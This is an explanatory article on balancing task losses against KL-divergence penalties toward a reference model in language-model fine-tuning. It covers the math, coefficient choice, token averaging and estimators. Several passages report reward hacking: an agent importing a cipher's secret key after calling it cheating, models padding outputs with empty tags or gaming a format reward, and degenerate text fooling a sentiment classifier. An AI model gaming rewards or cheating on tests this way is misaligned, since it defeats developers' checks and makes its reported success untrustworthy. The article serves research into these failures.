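# Balancing task losses against reference-model penalties in fine-tuning

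## Reference models, divergence penalties and the coefficient between them

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further, usually on much narrower material, to teach it a new task or style. This training can also disturb things nobody meant to change, such as the model's general knowledge or its refusal of harmful requests. A common remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the trained model's predictions move away from the copy's. The copy is usually taken before fine-tuning begins. A coefficient sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss.

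### What fine-tuning changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Fine-tuning formulas mostly use logarithms for this reason.

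In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts and answers for the model to imitate. At each token of the answer, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats when the correct token had a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 nats when the probability was 0.01.

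In reinforcement learning, the model, which this literature calls the policy, writes its own answers instead of copying given ones. Those answers are scored, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version. Labellers first wrote demonstrations for a round of supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the score. No reward model is necessary where a program can check the answer. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, scored mathematical answers as 1 or 0 and computer code by the fraction of its tests that it passed.

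Both methods teach the new behaviour by lowering a task loss, which is the cross-entropy in supervised fine-tuning and the negative reward in reinforcement learning.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far two models' predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

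the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under P. It is zero when the distributions match, it is never negative, and it has no upper limit. It also changes when P and Q trade places, which is why people who call it a distance are speaking loosely.

Take a harmful request, and suppose for simplicity that a model can open its reply with only "Sorry" or "Sure". The reference model gives these 0.99 and 0.01. After careless fine-tuning the new model gives them 0.5 each. Forward KL, from the reference to the new model, is

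0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

Reverse KL, from the new model to the reference, is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

The difference comes from "Sure", which has become fifty times more likely. Forward KL weights that change by 0.01, the word's probability under the reference model, while reverse KL weights it by 0.5, its probability under the fine-tuned model. If the reference model instead starts at 0.5 each and fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the two values swap, with forward KL at 1.61 and reverse KL at 0.64. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to new behaviors that were rare in the reference model, and forward KL to old behaviors that the new model has dropped.

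### The common objective

Anchoring a model to its reference means minimising

total loss = task loss + λ · KL,

where λ is the coefficient. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. Papers on reinforcement learning usually write β for λ and state the same thing as a quantity to maximise, reward minus β · KL.

The formula does not specify the direction of the KL divergence, and papers differ in which they use. For supervised fine-tuning, Elcock and colleagues add KL from the new model to the reference. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add KL from the reference to the new model, summed over the tokens of the training answers. Both compare the models on text from the training set, whereas reinforcement learning uses text that the new model has just written.

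Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the computation for that second case. The new model generates an answer, and both models then compute the log-probability of each token in it. Summing each model's log-probabilities and subtracting the reference model's total from the new model's gives a single-sample estimate of the reverse KL. The estimate is needed because the exact value is an average over all possible answers, which are too many to sum over.

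The direct way to get the reference probabilities is to keep a second, frozen model in memory, which takes a lot of memory if the model is large. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes the second copy unnecessary. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* explains that methods of this kind train a small number of additional parameters, the adapter, and leave the base model frozen. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* switches the adapter off while the program computes the reference probabilities, then switches it on again. The program still has to make a second pass through the network. The reference is also always the base model, so this approach is useful only if the developer wants to keep the base model's behaviour.

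### A price and a limit

The coefficient sets how heavily divergence from the reference model is weighted against the task loss. With a constraint, the task loss is instead minimised subject to KL staying below some limit δ. A large enough reduction in task loss can outweigh a penalty, but it can't justify exceeding δ under a constraint, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy that exactly maximises reward minus β times reverse KL. This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference is the model that opened with "Sorry" 99 per cent of the time, and a faulty reward gives 1 point for "Sure" and nothing for "Sorry". With β at 0.2, the best policy says "Sure" 60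 per cent of the time, at a reverse KL of 2.1 nats. If the reward for "Sure" is 2 points and β is unchanged, "Sure" rises to 99.6 per cent and the divergence to 4.56 nats, close to the maximum possible here of 4.61. A limit of 0.5 nats on the divergence would have held "Sure" to about 22 per cent in both cases.

For any given reward, some value of the coefficient β yields a divergence equal to a given limit, but the developer does not know that value in advance, and it changes with the reward. Divergence varies further in real training because runs stop well short of the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

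### Reasons for anchoring

The oldest reason for the KL penalty is to keep the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent positive. Adding a bonus for randomness did not fix the problem.

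A bug in the same project shows how narrow this protection can be. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favored the continuations people would rate lowest while still holding the model to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. Anchoring kept the prose coherent but did little to constrain its content.

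The penalty's second purpose is to keep the model from exploiting a flawed reward. A reward model learns from samples of the original model's writing, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike those samples. Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token penalty to reduce this over-optimisation. The concern is weaker when a program checks the answers, and practice has moved away from the penalty there. Lambert says in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on the state of the field in 2026, that the teams behind the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models train with no penalty towards a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues trained agents to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the coefficient to zero.

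Dropping the penalty because the reward is trustworthy ignores the penalty's other purposes, which include limiting forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much ability the model lost on old tasks. This held for both supervised and reinforcement learning, and Lambert reports the fit as R² = 0.96. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.52 in its own experiments, which in a linear fit would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. It notes that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The near-perfect fit came mostly from synthetic tasks, so the lower figure is probably the safer guide to ordinary fine-tuning. Neither correlation proves that penalising divergence prevents forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues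 did penalise it, but still saw scores fall on public language benchmarks, and mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to restore the scores.

The penalty's remaining purpose is to protect behaviour that earlier safety training put in place. Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, tasks with no evident bearing on safety. Supervised fine-tuning without a penalty shifted measures such as refusal, truthfulness and acceptance of shutdown by 4.96 percentage points on average, with individual shifts ranging from −26 to +18. About half the changes were improvements. A penalty shrinks such shifts, but it pulls the model towards the reference whether the reference was better or worse, so it can also undo improvements. A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up that model's preferences when the outputs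 are unrelated to them, even if they are just lists of numbers, and Yanagisawa and colleagues add the penalty to keep such traits out.

These purposes require different kinds of closeness to the reference model. To stop a policy from exploiting its reward, the penalty must act on the text the policy generates during training. Preserving refusals requires closeness on prompts that a mathematics dataset may never contain, and a small divergence on algebra is at best indirect evidence of that.

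### Where the penalty came from

The idea entered language modelling from control theory, where "KL control" means maximising a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network to predict the next note on 30,000 melodies, froze one copy, and trained another with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They knew the rules were crude, so they also penalised divergence from the frozen copy, which held what the rules left out. The share of notes that were part of an excessive repetition fell from 63.3 per cent in the original network to almost none after training. A comparison model trained with the rewards alone drifted until its choices were essentially random, as measured by the frozen copy's probabilities. When the team turned to generating drug-like molecules,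 the network learned to score well by printing long chains of carbon atoms, even with the penalty, and the team had to patch the reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large pretrained language models and replaced the hand-written rules with human judgements. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model on the choices, and subtracted from its score β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues used the same form of objective, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference.

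Jaques and colleagues chose the weight between reward and divergence that produced the melodies they found most pleasing. Later methods are more systematic but little closer to limiting drift. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to select fine-tuning data, added a reference penalty to two rival methods, tried four coefficients including zero, and kept whichever gave the best geometric mean of accuracy on the new task and on the material to be preserved. It left divergence to be measured afterwards and set no ceiling on it when choosing the coefficient. Other developers rescale the penalty to match the task loss, or take its logarithm, so that neither term dominates. If the weight is chosen for convenience in these ways, what still limits drift?

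## What a fixed coefficient holds constant

Many fine-tuning recipes keep λ constant for the whole run. This fixes how far the task loss must fall to justify one more nat of divergence, but not the total divergence. The total depends on how much the task loss can fall at that rate, so the same λ can leave one model almost where it started and move another far away.

### Where training settles

Write L for the task loss and K for the KL divergence from the reference model. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower L + λK, and it can settle only where the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero:

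∇L + λ∇K = 0.

Where the sum of the task loss and λ times the divergence K is at a minimum, any small change to the weights that adds 0.01 nats of divergence lowers the task loss by 0.01 × λ, so the total stays the same. λ is therefore an exchange rate, in units of task loss per nat. This condition depends on the slope of K but not its value, so it can hold at a divergence of 0.1 nats or 10 nats.

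*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) compares several policies on a toy problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93 per cent of the time and roughly keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single answer. Calculated from the listed probabilities, their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore adds 0.05 of reward and 0.78 nats of divergence, a gain of 0.064 per nat. The first policy has the higher reward minus penalty when λ is above 0.064, and the second does when λ is below it.

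A fixed λ does guarantee something. On a given task, raising it never increases the divergence at the optimum. It also ties divergence to progress. The starting model, if it is also the reference, has K = 0, so any later model with a lower total loss must satisfy

K < (fall in task loss) / λ.

If the penalty coefficient λ is 0.05 and the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the KL divergence K from the reference model must be under 10 nats. This limit is loose, because a model can stay within it and still always give an answer that the reference model gave once in 22,000 attempts. The limit also depends on how much the reward rises, so it can't be calculated from λ alone.

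Under a fixed KL penalty, divergence settles where any further increase would add more penalty than reward, so a larger reward moves that point outwards. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, instead write the penalty as a limit, KL ≤ δ. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming with a fixed penalty, the divergence levelled off early, which they took as a sign that the policy had reached the edge of a permitted region. A penalty sets no such boundary, and the curve more likely flattened because further divergence no longer earned enough reward to offset the added penalty.

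### The optimum for a rewarded answer

In reinforcement learning the settling point has an exact formula. Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the new model's probability of answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's, and r(y) the reward. The task is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while keeping the probabilities π(y) summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the steps. Add a constant c, a Lagrange multiplier, to enforce the sum, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

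r(y) − λ [ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + c = 0.

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating turns this into

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the result that Ziegler and colleagues used. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference.

The derivation assumes that the network can represent any distribution, which no real network can. Dymetman gives an identity that holds for any policy π: the objective equals λ · [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Maximising the objective over the policies a network can represent therefore selects the one nearest to π* in reverse KL.

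Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the new model is the old ratio multiplied by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. A fixed coefficient holds this multiplier constant at the optimum. If one answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the multiplier is 7.4 at λ = 0.5, 55 at λ = 0.25, and about 485 million at λ = 0.05.

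### A worked example

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two outcomes are enough to describe the whole problem, however many answers exist. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts: one between the two models' chances of being correct, one among the correct answers, and one among the wrong ones. The best policy for a given success rate keeps the reference model's proportions inside each group, so the last two parts vanish. The optimum then depends only on λ and on q, the reference model's probability of a correct answer:

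p = q·exp(1/λ) / ( q·exp(1/λ) + 1 − q ).

If q is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the optimum raises the probability of the rewarded answer to 45 per cent, with a divergence of 0.41 nats from the reference model. Doubling the reward for a correct answer to 2 has the same effect as halving λ to 0.25, because only the ratio of reward to λ enters the formula. The probability of the rewarded answer rises to 86 per cent and the divergence nearly quadruples to 1.58 nats, even though λ is still 0.5.

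The starting probability of a correct answer, q, matters as much. The table gives the success rate and the reverse KL at the optimum for a reward of 1. Its last column gives −ln q, the divergence of a model that is always correct. The divergence at the optimum can approach this value but not exceed it.

| Reference probability q | Success at λ = 0.5 | KL (nats) | Success at λ = 0.25 | KL (nats) | Ceiling (nats) |
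|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 5.2% | 0.16 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 36% | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.41 | 86% | 1.58 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 | 98% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 98.5% | 0.06 | 99.8% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.25, the divergence is about 0.16 nats when the reference gave the answer one time in a thousand, and about 1.6 nats when it gave the answer one time in ten. The model moves furthest when the answer was neither very rare nor already common, because a very rare answer stays rare even after its odds grow 55-fold, and a common one has little room to rise. Total drift therefore depends partly on the dataset's mix of difficulties.

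A weak penalty can still make a rare answer dominant. At λ = 0.05, the answer that began at one in a thousand becomes almost certain, and the divergence reaches its ceiling of 6.9 nats. Cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the divergence on that prompt by about 830. A developer who copies a coefficient from a published run gets the penalty per nat of divergence, measured in that run's reward units. Any limit on drift in that run came from its rewards and prompts, which the coefficient does not specify.

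### The units of the reward

Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the result of fine-tuning, whereas adding a constant does not, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Few people deliberately choose the scale of a reward model's scores. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, using a formula that *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out: the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two scores. If people prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time, a well-fitted model puts the scores about 1 apart. If they prefer it 95 per cent of the time, the gap is 2.9. In the example above, with q at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, this greater agreement among labellers weakens the anchoring, raising the divergence from 0.41 nats to 2.13.

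Some algorithms rescale rewards automatically, but by an amount that varies between prompts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling all the rewards then has no effect. But for rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model gets right half the time, and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1 or 99 per cent of the time. Dividing by it multiplies the reward by two in the first case and by about ten in the second.

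*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of GRPO that divides the task reward by its standard deviation but leaves the KL penalty undivided. The exchange rate between reward and penalty is then half the stated coefficient on some prompts and a tenth of it on others, and it shifts as the model improves. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists a setting that subtracts the average reward but skips the division. A coefficient of 0.05 would therefore mean different things in the two set-ups, even with the same prompts and checker.

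### The same coefficient in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning replaces the reward with cross-entropy, and the same λ then buys a different distance again. Swamy and colleagues write both kinds of training as one objective, a term for how well the model fits the data plus a coefficient times the reverse KL to the reference model. Suppose the training data always give one particular answer, to which the reference model assigned probability q. For two outcomes, setting the derivative to zero gives

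1/p = λ · [ ln( p/(1 − p) ) − ln( q/(1 − q) ) ].

This has no simple solution, but p can be found with a calculator. With λ at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the answer's probability rises to 68 per cent and the divergence to 0.97 nats, against 45 per cent and 0.41 nats in the reinforcement-learning case. The gap is far wider with q at 0.001, where the probability rises to 32 per cent at 1.61 nats, against 0.7 per cent at 0.008 nats with a reward of 1.

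The difference comes from the left-hand side. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to an answer's probability p has magnitude 1/p, which is very large when the answer is improbable. With a reward of 1, the gradient of expected reward is 1 at any probability. Supervised examples are therefore especially effective at teaching answers the reference model almost never gave, and compliance with a harmful request is often one of these. A λ that keeps such answers rare in reinforcement learning may do little to keep them rare when the model is fine-tuned on a handful of demonstrations.

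### Coefficients in current recipes

Published recipes in 2025 and 2026 mostly use a small constant coefficient or no penalty. According to Lambert, open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's open training code, defaults to a static 0.05 applied directly in the loss. *REBEL* (2024) also used 0.05 for all five algorithms it compared on a summarisation task. Sharing one value made sense there because every algorithm used the same reward model and prompts, but it isn't evidence that 0.05 suits training with a program that marks mathematics as right or wrong.

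Defaults are also a poor guide to the coefficients people use. Lambert plots an open-instruct run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with the coefficient set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape, and it may be, but nothing in the objective kept the divergence at that level. Ivison and colleagues used the same code to train terminal agents without a penalty.

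*GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes omitting the penalty in the reasoning stage. (The β = 2 in its list of settings limits how far the probabilities computed in training may differ from those computed when the answers were generated; it is not the penalty's coefficient.) According to Lambert, Kimi has omitted the penalty since K2. But Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, count DeepSeek-R1 among the large recipes that kept it, and Liao and colleagues kept it with a coefficient of 0.0001.

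None of these values states an amount of drift that its developers were prepared to accept. Dymetman calls β opaque for this reason and proposes choosing a target success rate, then solving for the coefficient. With two outcomes the calculation is short:

1/λ = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) − ln( q/(1 − q) ),

where μ is the target. For 90 per cent success, λ should be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds one time in ten, and 0.11 if it succeeds one time in a thousand. This is easier to reason about than a bare coefficient. It still controls success and leaves the divergence to follow, at 1.76 nats in the first case and 5.89 in the second. Holding the divergence itself to a chosen value takes an explicit limit, or a coefficient that changes during training. *FG-ExPO* (2026) objects to fixed coefficients on related grounds, because they ignore the model's growing competence.

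### Reasons for dropping the term

*GLM-5*'s developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the formula for the optimum supports that reasoning for task performance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that any positive coefficient leaves the optimal policy short of perfect success, but the shortfall can be tiny. With q at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the optimal policy fails about once in 54 million attempts. A penalty of that size slows training more than it lowers the highest achievable success rate.

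Experiments on task performance support the same conclusion. Mittal and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and found that lower coefficients gave higher and more stable accuracy. However, their penalty pulled towards a sharpened version of the starting model, one that exaggerates its existing preferences, and training towards that target alone was unstable. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an ordinary reference model than it first seems. With a small penalty, Ivison and colleagues saw milder collapses but less reward. They reported this trade-off in only one sentence of the first version of their paper, with no coefficient or scores, and left it out of the later version.

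A second argument, from Lambert, is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, so the penalty is less needed. *GLM-5* partly supports this, describing learned models for scoring finished answers as more open to exploitation than its other reward sources. A program that checks a number against the correct one does leave little to exploit.

Many supposedly checkable rewards are weaker than that. In *GLM-5*, some of the right-or-wrong verdicts in the reasoning stage come from judge models. Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 terminal tasks and later had a language model audit them. It flagged 76 per cent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11 per cent as leaking the answer. The researchers repaired most of the flagged tasks and discarded the rest. They still found two cases in which their trained 9-billion-parameter model cheated, though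 both attempts scored zero. In one, the model was meant to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's memory, after describing this as cheating in its own reasoning.

Checkable rewards are harder to exploit when the checkers are good, which a developer has to establish. A small penalty would not necessarily make up for bad checkers. With a reward of 1 and λ at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a successful exploit by 485 million, the same factor as for an honest solution. Liao and colleagues saw such exploits with a coefficient of 0.0001. Their model earned the reward for correct formatting while leaving out the observations the format was meant to hold. When they added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with extra empty tags.

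The third argument is that the penalty measures the wrong distance for the failures that now matter most. Agents take many steps, and the software that generates their answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. Lambert identifies the main problem as drift from this sampling distribution rather than from the starting model. Ivison and colleagues often saw training runs collapse after 300 steps. The instability grew once tasks passed ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns. To address it, they excluded tokens on which the two sets of probabilities differed too much, used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, and sampled larger groups of answers. These measures stabilise each update but do not limit how far many stable updates can move the model from its starting point.

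### Reasons for keeping it

Several teams found that training broke down without the penalty. Liao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Training collapsed when the coefficient was zero but not when it was 0.0001. A coefficient that small barely restrains the model at the optimum, since a full nat of divergence subtracts only 0.0001 points of reward. If it prevented the collapse, it did so by stabilizing the path of training. The team suspected that the effect might be specific to their kind of problem.

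Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their unpenalised runs, where the reward rose, then dropped suddenly as the divergence shot up. They call removing the penalty "often unwise", although they also think the penalty holds back performance. They propose a different constraint, in which the reference model lightly corrects the policy's answers and the policy learns from the corrections. By contrast, Mittal and colleagues' unpenalised runs were stable. The experiments differ in model, task and algorithm, so the need for a penalty probably depends on the set-up. All of them judged success by reward or task accuracy, which shows little about refusals or other trained-in behaviour.

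Setting λ to zero is also mathematically different from making it very small. As λ approaches zero with 0-or-1 rewards, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. This is the always-correct policy closest to the reference. At exactly zero, the objective gives every always-correct policy the same score, including one that always repeats a single answer. In Dymetman's five-answer problem, the filtered model is 0.69 nats from the reference, while a policy that gives only the least likely correct answer is 2.30 nats away and earns the same reward.

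In practice, a tiny coefficient offers only part of this benefit. A real network usually can't reproduce the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering λ then favours whichever reachable policy is correct slightly more often, even if it no longer produces most of the possible correct answers. The 88-per-cent policy described earlier is favoured for this reason. A small penalty favours the policy closer to the reference model when two policies are equally successful, but a modest gain in success outweighs it.

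The remaining reason is forgetting. *GLM-5* omits the penalty from its reasoning stage, but reports that training for one goal after another can steadily degrade abilities the model acquired earlier. Its final stage repairs this by distillation, which trains the model to match the probabilities of teachers, here the last checkpoints of the earlier stages. The model writes an answer, and the training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. Averaged over the model's answers, this signal is the negative of the reverse KL to the teacher. In effect, the final stage uses the omitted penalty as its objective, with several reference models and no reward to trade against it. The prompts come from the teachers' own reinforcement-learning datasets, so this stage pulls the model back most directly on the kinds of task those datasets contain.

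## How averaging, direction and estimators change the penalty

The formulas for the optimum assume that λ multiplies the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. In training code, λ often multiplies a different quantity under the same name. The code may average the divergence over tokens, measure it in the other direction, or use an estimate whose gradient differs from the divergence's. These choices can change the strength of the penalty several hundredfold at the same λ.

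### Sums and means over tokens

The divergence over whole answers is a sum over their tokens. Suppose the fine-tuned model differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token over a 400-token answer. The sum is 4 nats and the mean is 0.01. If λ is 0.05 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the summed penalty is a fifth of the reward and the averaged penalty is 1/2000 of it.

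Averaging the penalty over 400 tokens has the same effect as dividing λ by 400. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.5 multiplied the odds of a rewarded answer by 7.4. With averaging, it acts like 0.00125 and multiplies them by e^800, so the penalty barely anchors the model to the reference at the optimum.

A single function argument can determine whether a program sums the penalty over an answer's tokens or averages it. Lambert's sample code first computes the summed log-ratio, then calls PyTorch's *kl_div* function with the reduction "batchmean", which adds the divergence over every token and vocabulary entry and divides by the number of answers. Both calculations give nats per answer. If a developer first flattens the batch so that every token has its own row, "batchmean" returns nats per token instead. The option "mean" divides by both the total number of tokens and the vocabulary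 size. With 400-token answers and a vocabulary of 150,000, this makes the penalty 60 million times smaller than the per-answer sum.

Dividing the penalty by the number of tokens doesn't change its strength relative to the task loss if the task loss is divided by the same number. Supervised fine-tuning code usually averages cross-entropy over tokens, so averaging the penalty over the same tokens keeps the ratio that two sums would have. Adding a summed penalty to an averaged cross-entropy makes the penalty 400 times stronger for 400-token answers than averaging both would. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for GRPO that averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of each answer, then over answers. This keeps the ratio between the two terms within an answer, but each token of a 100-token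 answer counts four times as much as each token of a 400-token one. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) instead divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token the same weight.

Summing the divergence over tokens gives long answers larger penalties. At 0.01 nats per token, a 4,000-token chain of reasoning diverges by 40 nats. With λ at 0.05, the penalty is 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer, so a model with this penalty in its reward can raise its score by writing less.

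Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it dilutes a departure concentrated in a few tokens. One example is the model that came to begin half its replies to a harmful request with "Sure", compared with 1 per cent for the reference. Such a reply has a log-ratio of 3.9 nats at its first token. If both models assign the same probabilities to the next 399 tokens, the mean is 0.0098 nats per token, about the same as for an answer whose style has shifted slightly throughout. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first words of its reply, so a low per-token average is weak evidence that it still refuses harmful requests.

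### Forward KL on fixed text, reverse KL on new text

The direction of the KL penalty largely determines whether it preserves the reference model's occasional behaviours or discourages new ones. If the reference model asks a clarifying question in 10 per cent of its replies, and fine-tuning removes those questions but leaves the other replies in their old proportions, reverse KL is only 0.105 nats, while forward KL is infinite. If fine-tuning instead gives 10 per cent of the probability to a reply that the reference produced once in a million times, again leaving the other replies in proportion, reverse KL is 1.06 nats and forward KL is 0.105.

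The penalty also depends on the text used to compute the divergence. Forward KL should average over the reference model's own outputs, but supervised fine-tuning code usually reuses the training examples. It can compare the full next-token distributions exactly at each position, but only for the contexts in those examples, so anything the new model writes after departing from them adds nothing to the penalty. Reverse KL on the new model's own samples covers that text but misses text the model no longer writes. For example, a thousand replies from the model that dropped its clarifying questions contain none of those questions to compare. The change shows up only as an 11 per cent increase in the probability of each remaining reply.

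Developers can also get the direction wrong. PyTorch's *kl_div* averages under its second argument, whereas KL(P ‖ Q) averages under its first. Swapping the arguments turns one penalty into the other without raising an error.

A penalty on forward KL from the reference model grows when the model loses probability on its old behaviours, so the argument that forward KL causes more forgetting does not apply to it. That argument concerns divergence from the task's target. Lambert explains it with a model that has an old cluster of behaviours and a new one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to the training data, which pulls probability out of the old cluster to cover the new data. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to the reward-tilted reference, and can move the new cluster while leaving the old one alone.

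Task scores do not clearly favour either direction. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with forward or reverse KL and tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition. After 400 steps, one pair of otherwise matching versions scored 59 per cent with forward KL and 45 per cent with reverse KL on the 2024 problems, but 47 per cent with forward KL and 53 per cent with reverse KL on the 2025 problems. Their penalty pulled each model towards a recent copy of itself, which they replaced periodically, so these runs provide little evidence about closeness to the starting checkpoint.

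### Three estimators

In reinforcement learning, programs usually estimate the divergence from the tokens the model happened to write. Let r be the reference model's probability of such a token divided by the new model's. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare three estimators that the researcher John Schulman described in 2020:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

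k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first estimator, k1, is the plain log-ratio. It is correct on average, but it is negative for any token that the reference model rated as more likely than the new model did. k3 adds r − 1, which averages zero under the new model because multiplying the new model's probabilities by r gives the reference model's, and those sum to one. k3 is therefore also correct on average, and it is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is wrong.

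The table applies all three to the model that came to open half its replies with "Sure". The true reverse KL is 1.61 nats.

| Estimator | "Sorry" (r = 1.98) | "Sure" (r = 0.02) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.68 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| k2 | 0.23 | 7.65 | 3.94 |
| k3 | 0.30 | 2.93 | 1.61 |

Many developers prefer k3 because its values vary less than k1's, but that advantage disappears when the new distribution is much narrower than the reference. Liu and colleagues estimated the divergence of a narrow bell curve from a wide one four times, with 10,000 samples each time. The true value was 1.13. The k1 averages fell between 1.126 and 1.135, but the k3 averages were 0.66, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.98. Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's range of answers, so a chart of k3 during training may understate the drift.

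### Placing the penalty in the reward or the loss

A good estimate of the divergence can still have a useless gradient. When the model's weights change, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons: k takes a different value on each answer, and the model writes different answers. The gradient has a term for each:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ln π(y)],

where E is the average over answers y that the new model writes, and π(y) is its probability of writing y. A program that adds k to the loss differentiates it on text already written, and gets only the first term. A program that subtracts k from the reward treats it as a fixed score, and gets only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the first practice in a number of open-source projects and papers and showed that it generally gives the wrong gradient.

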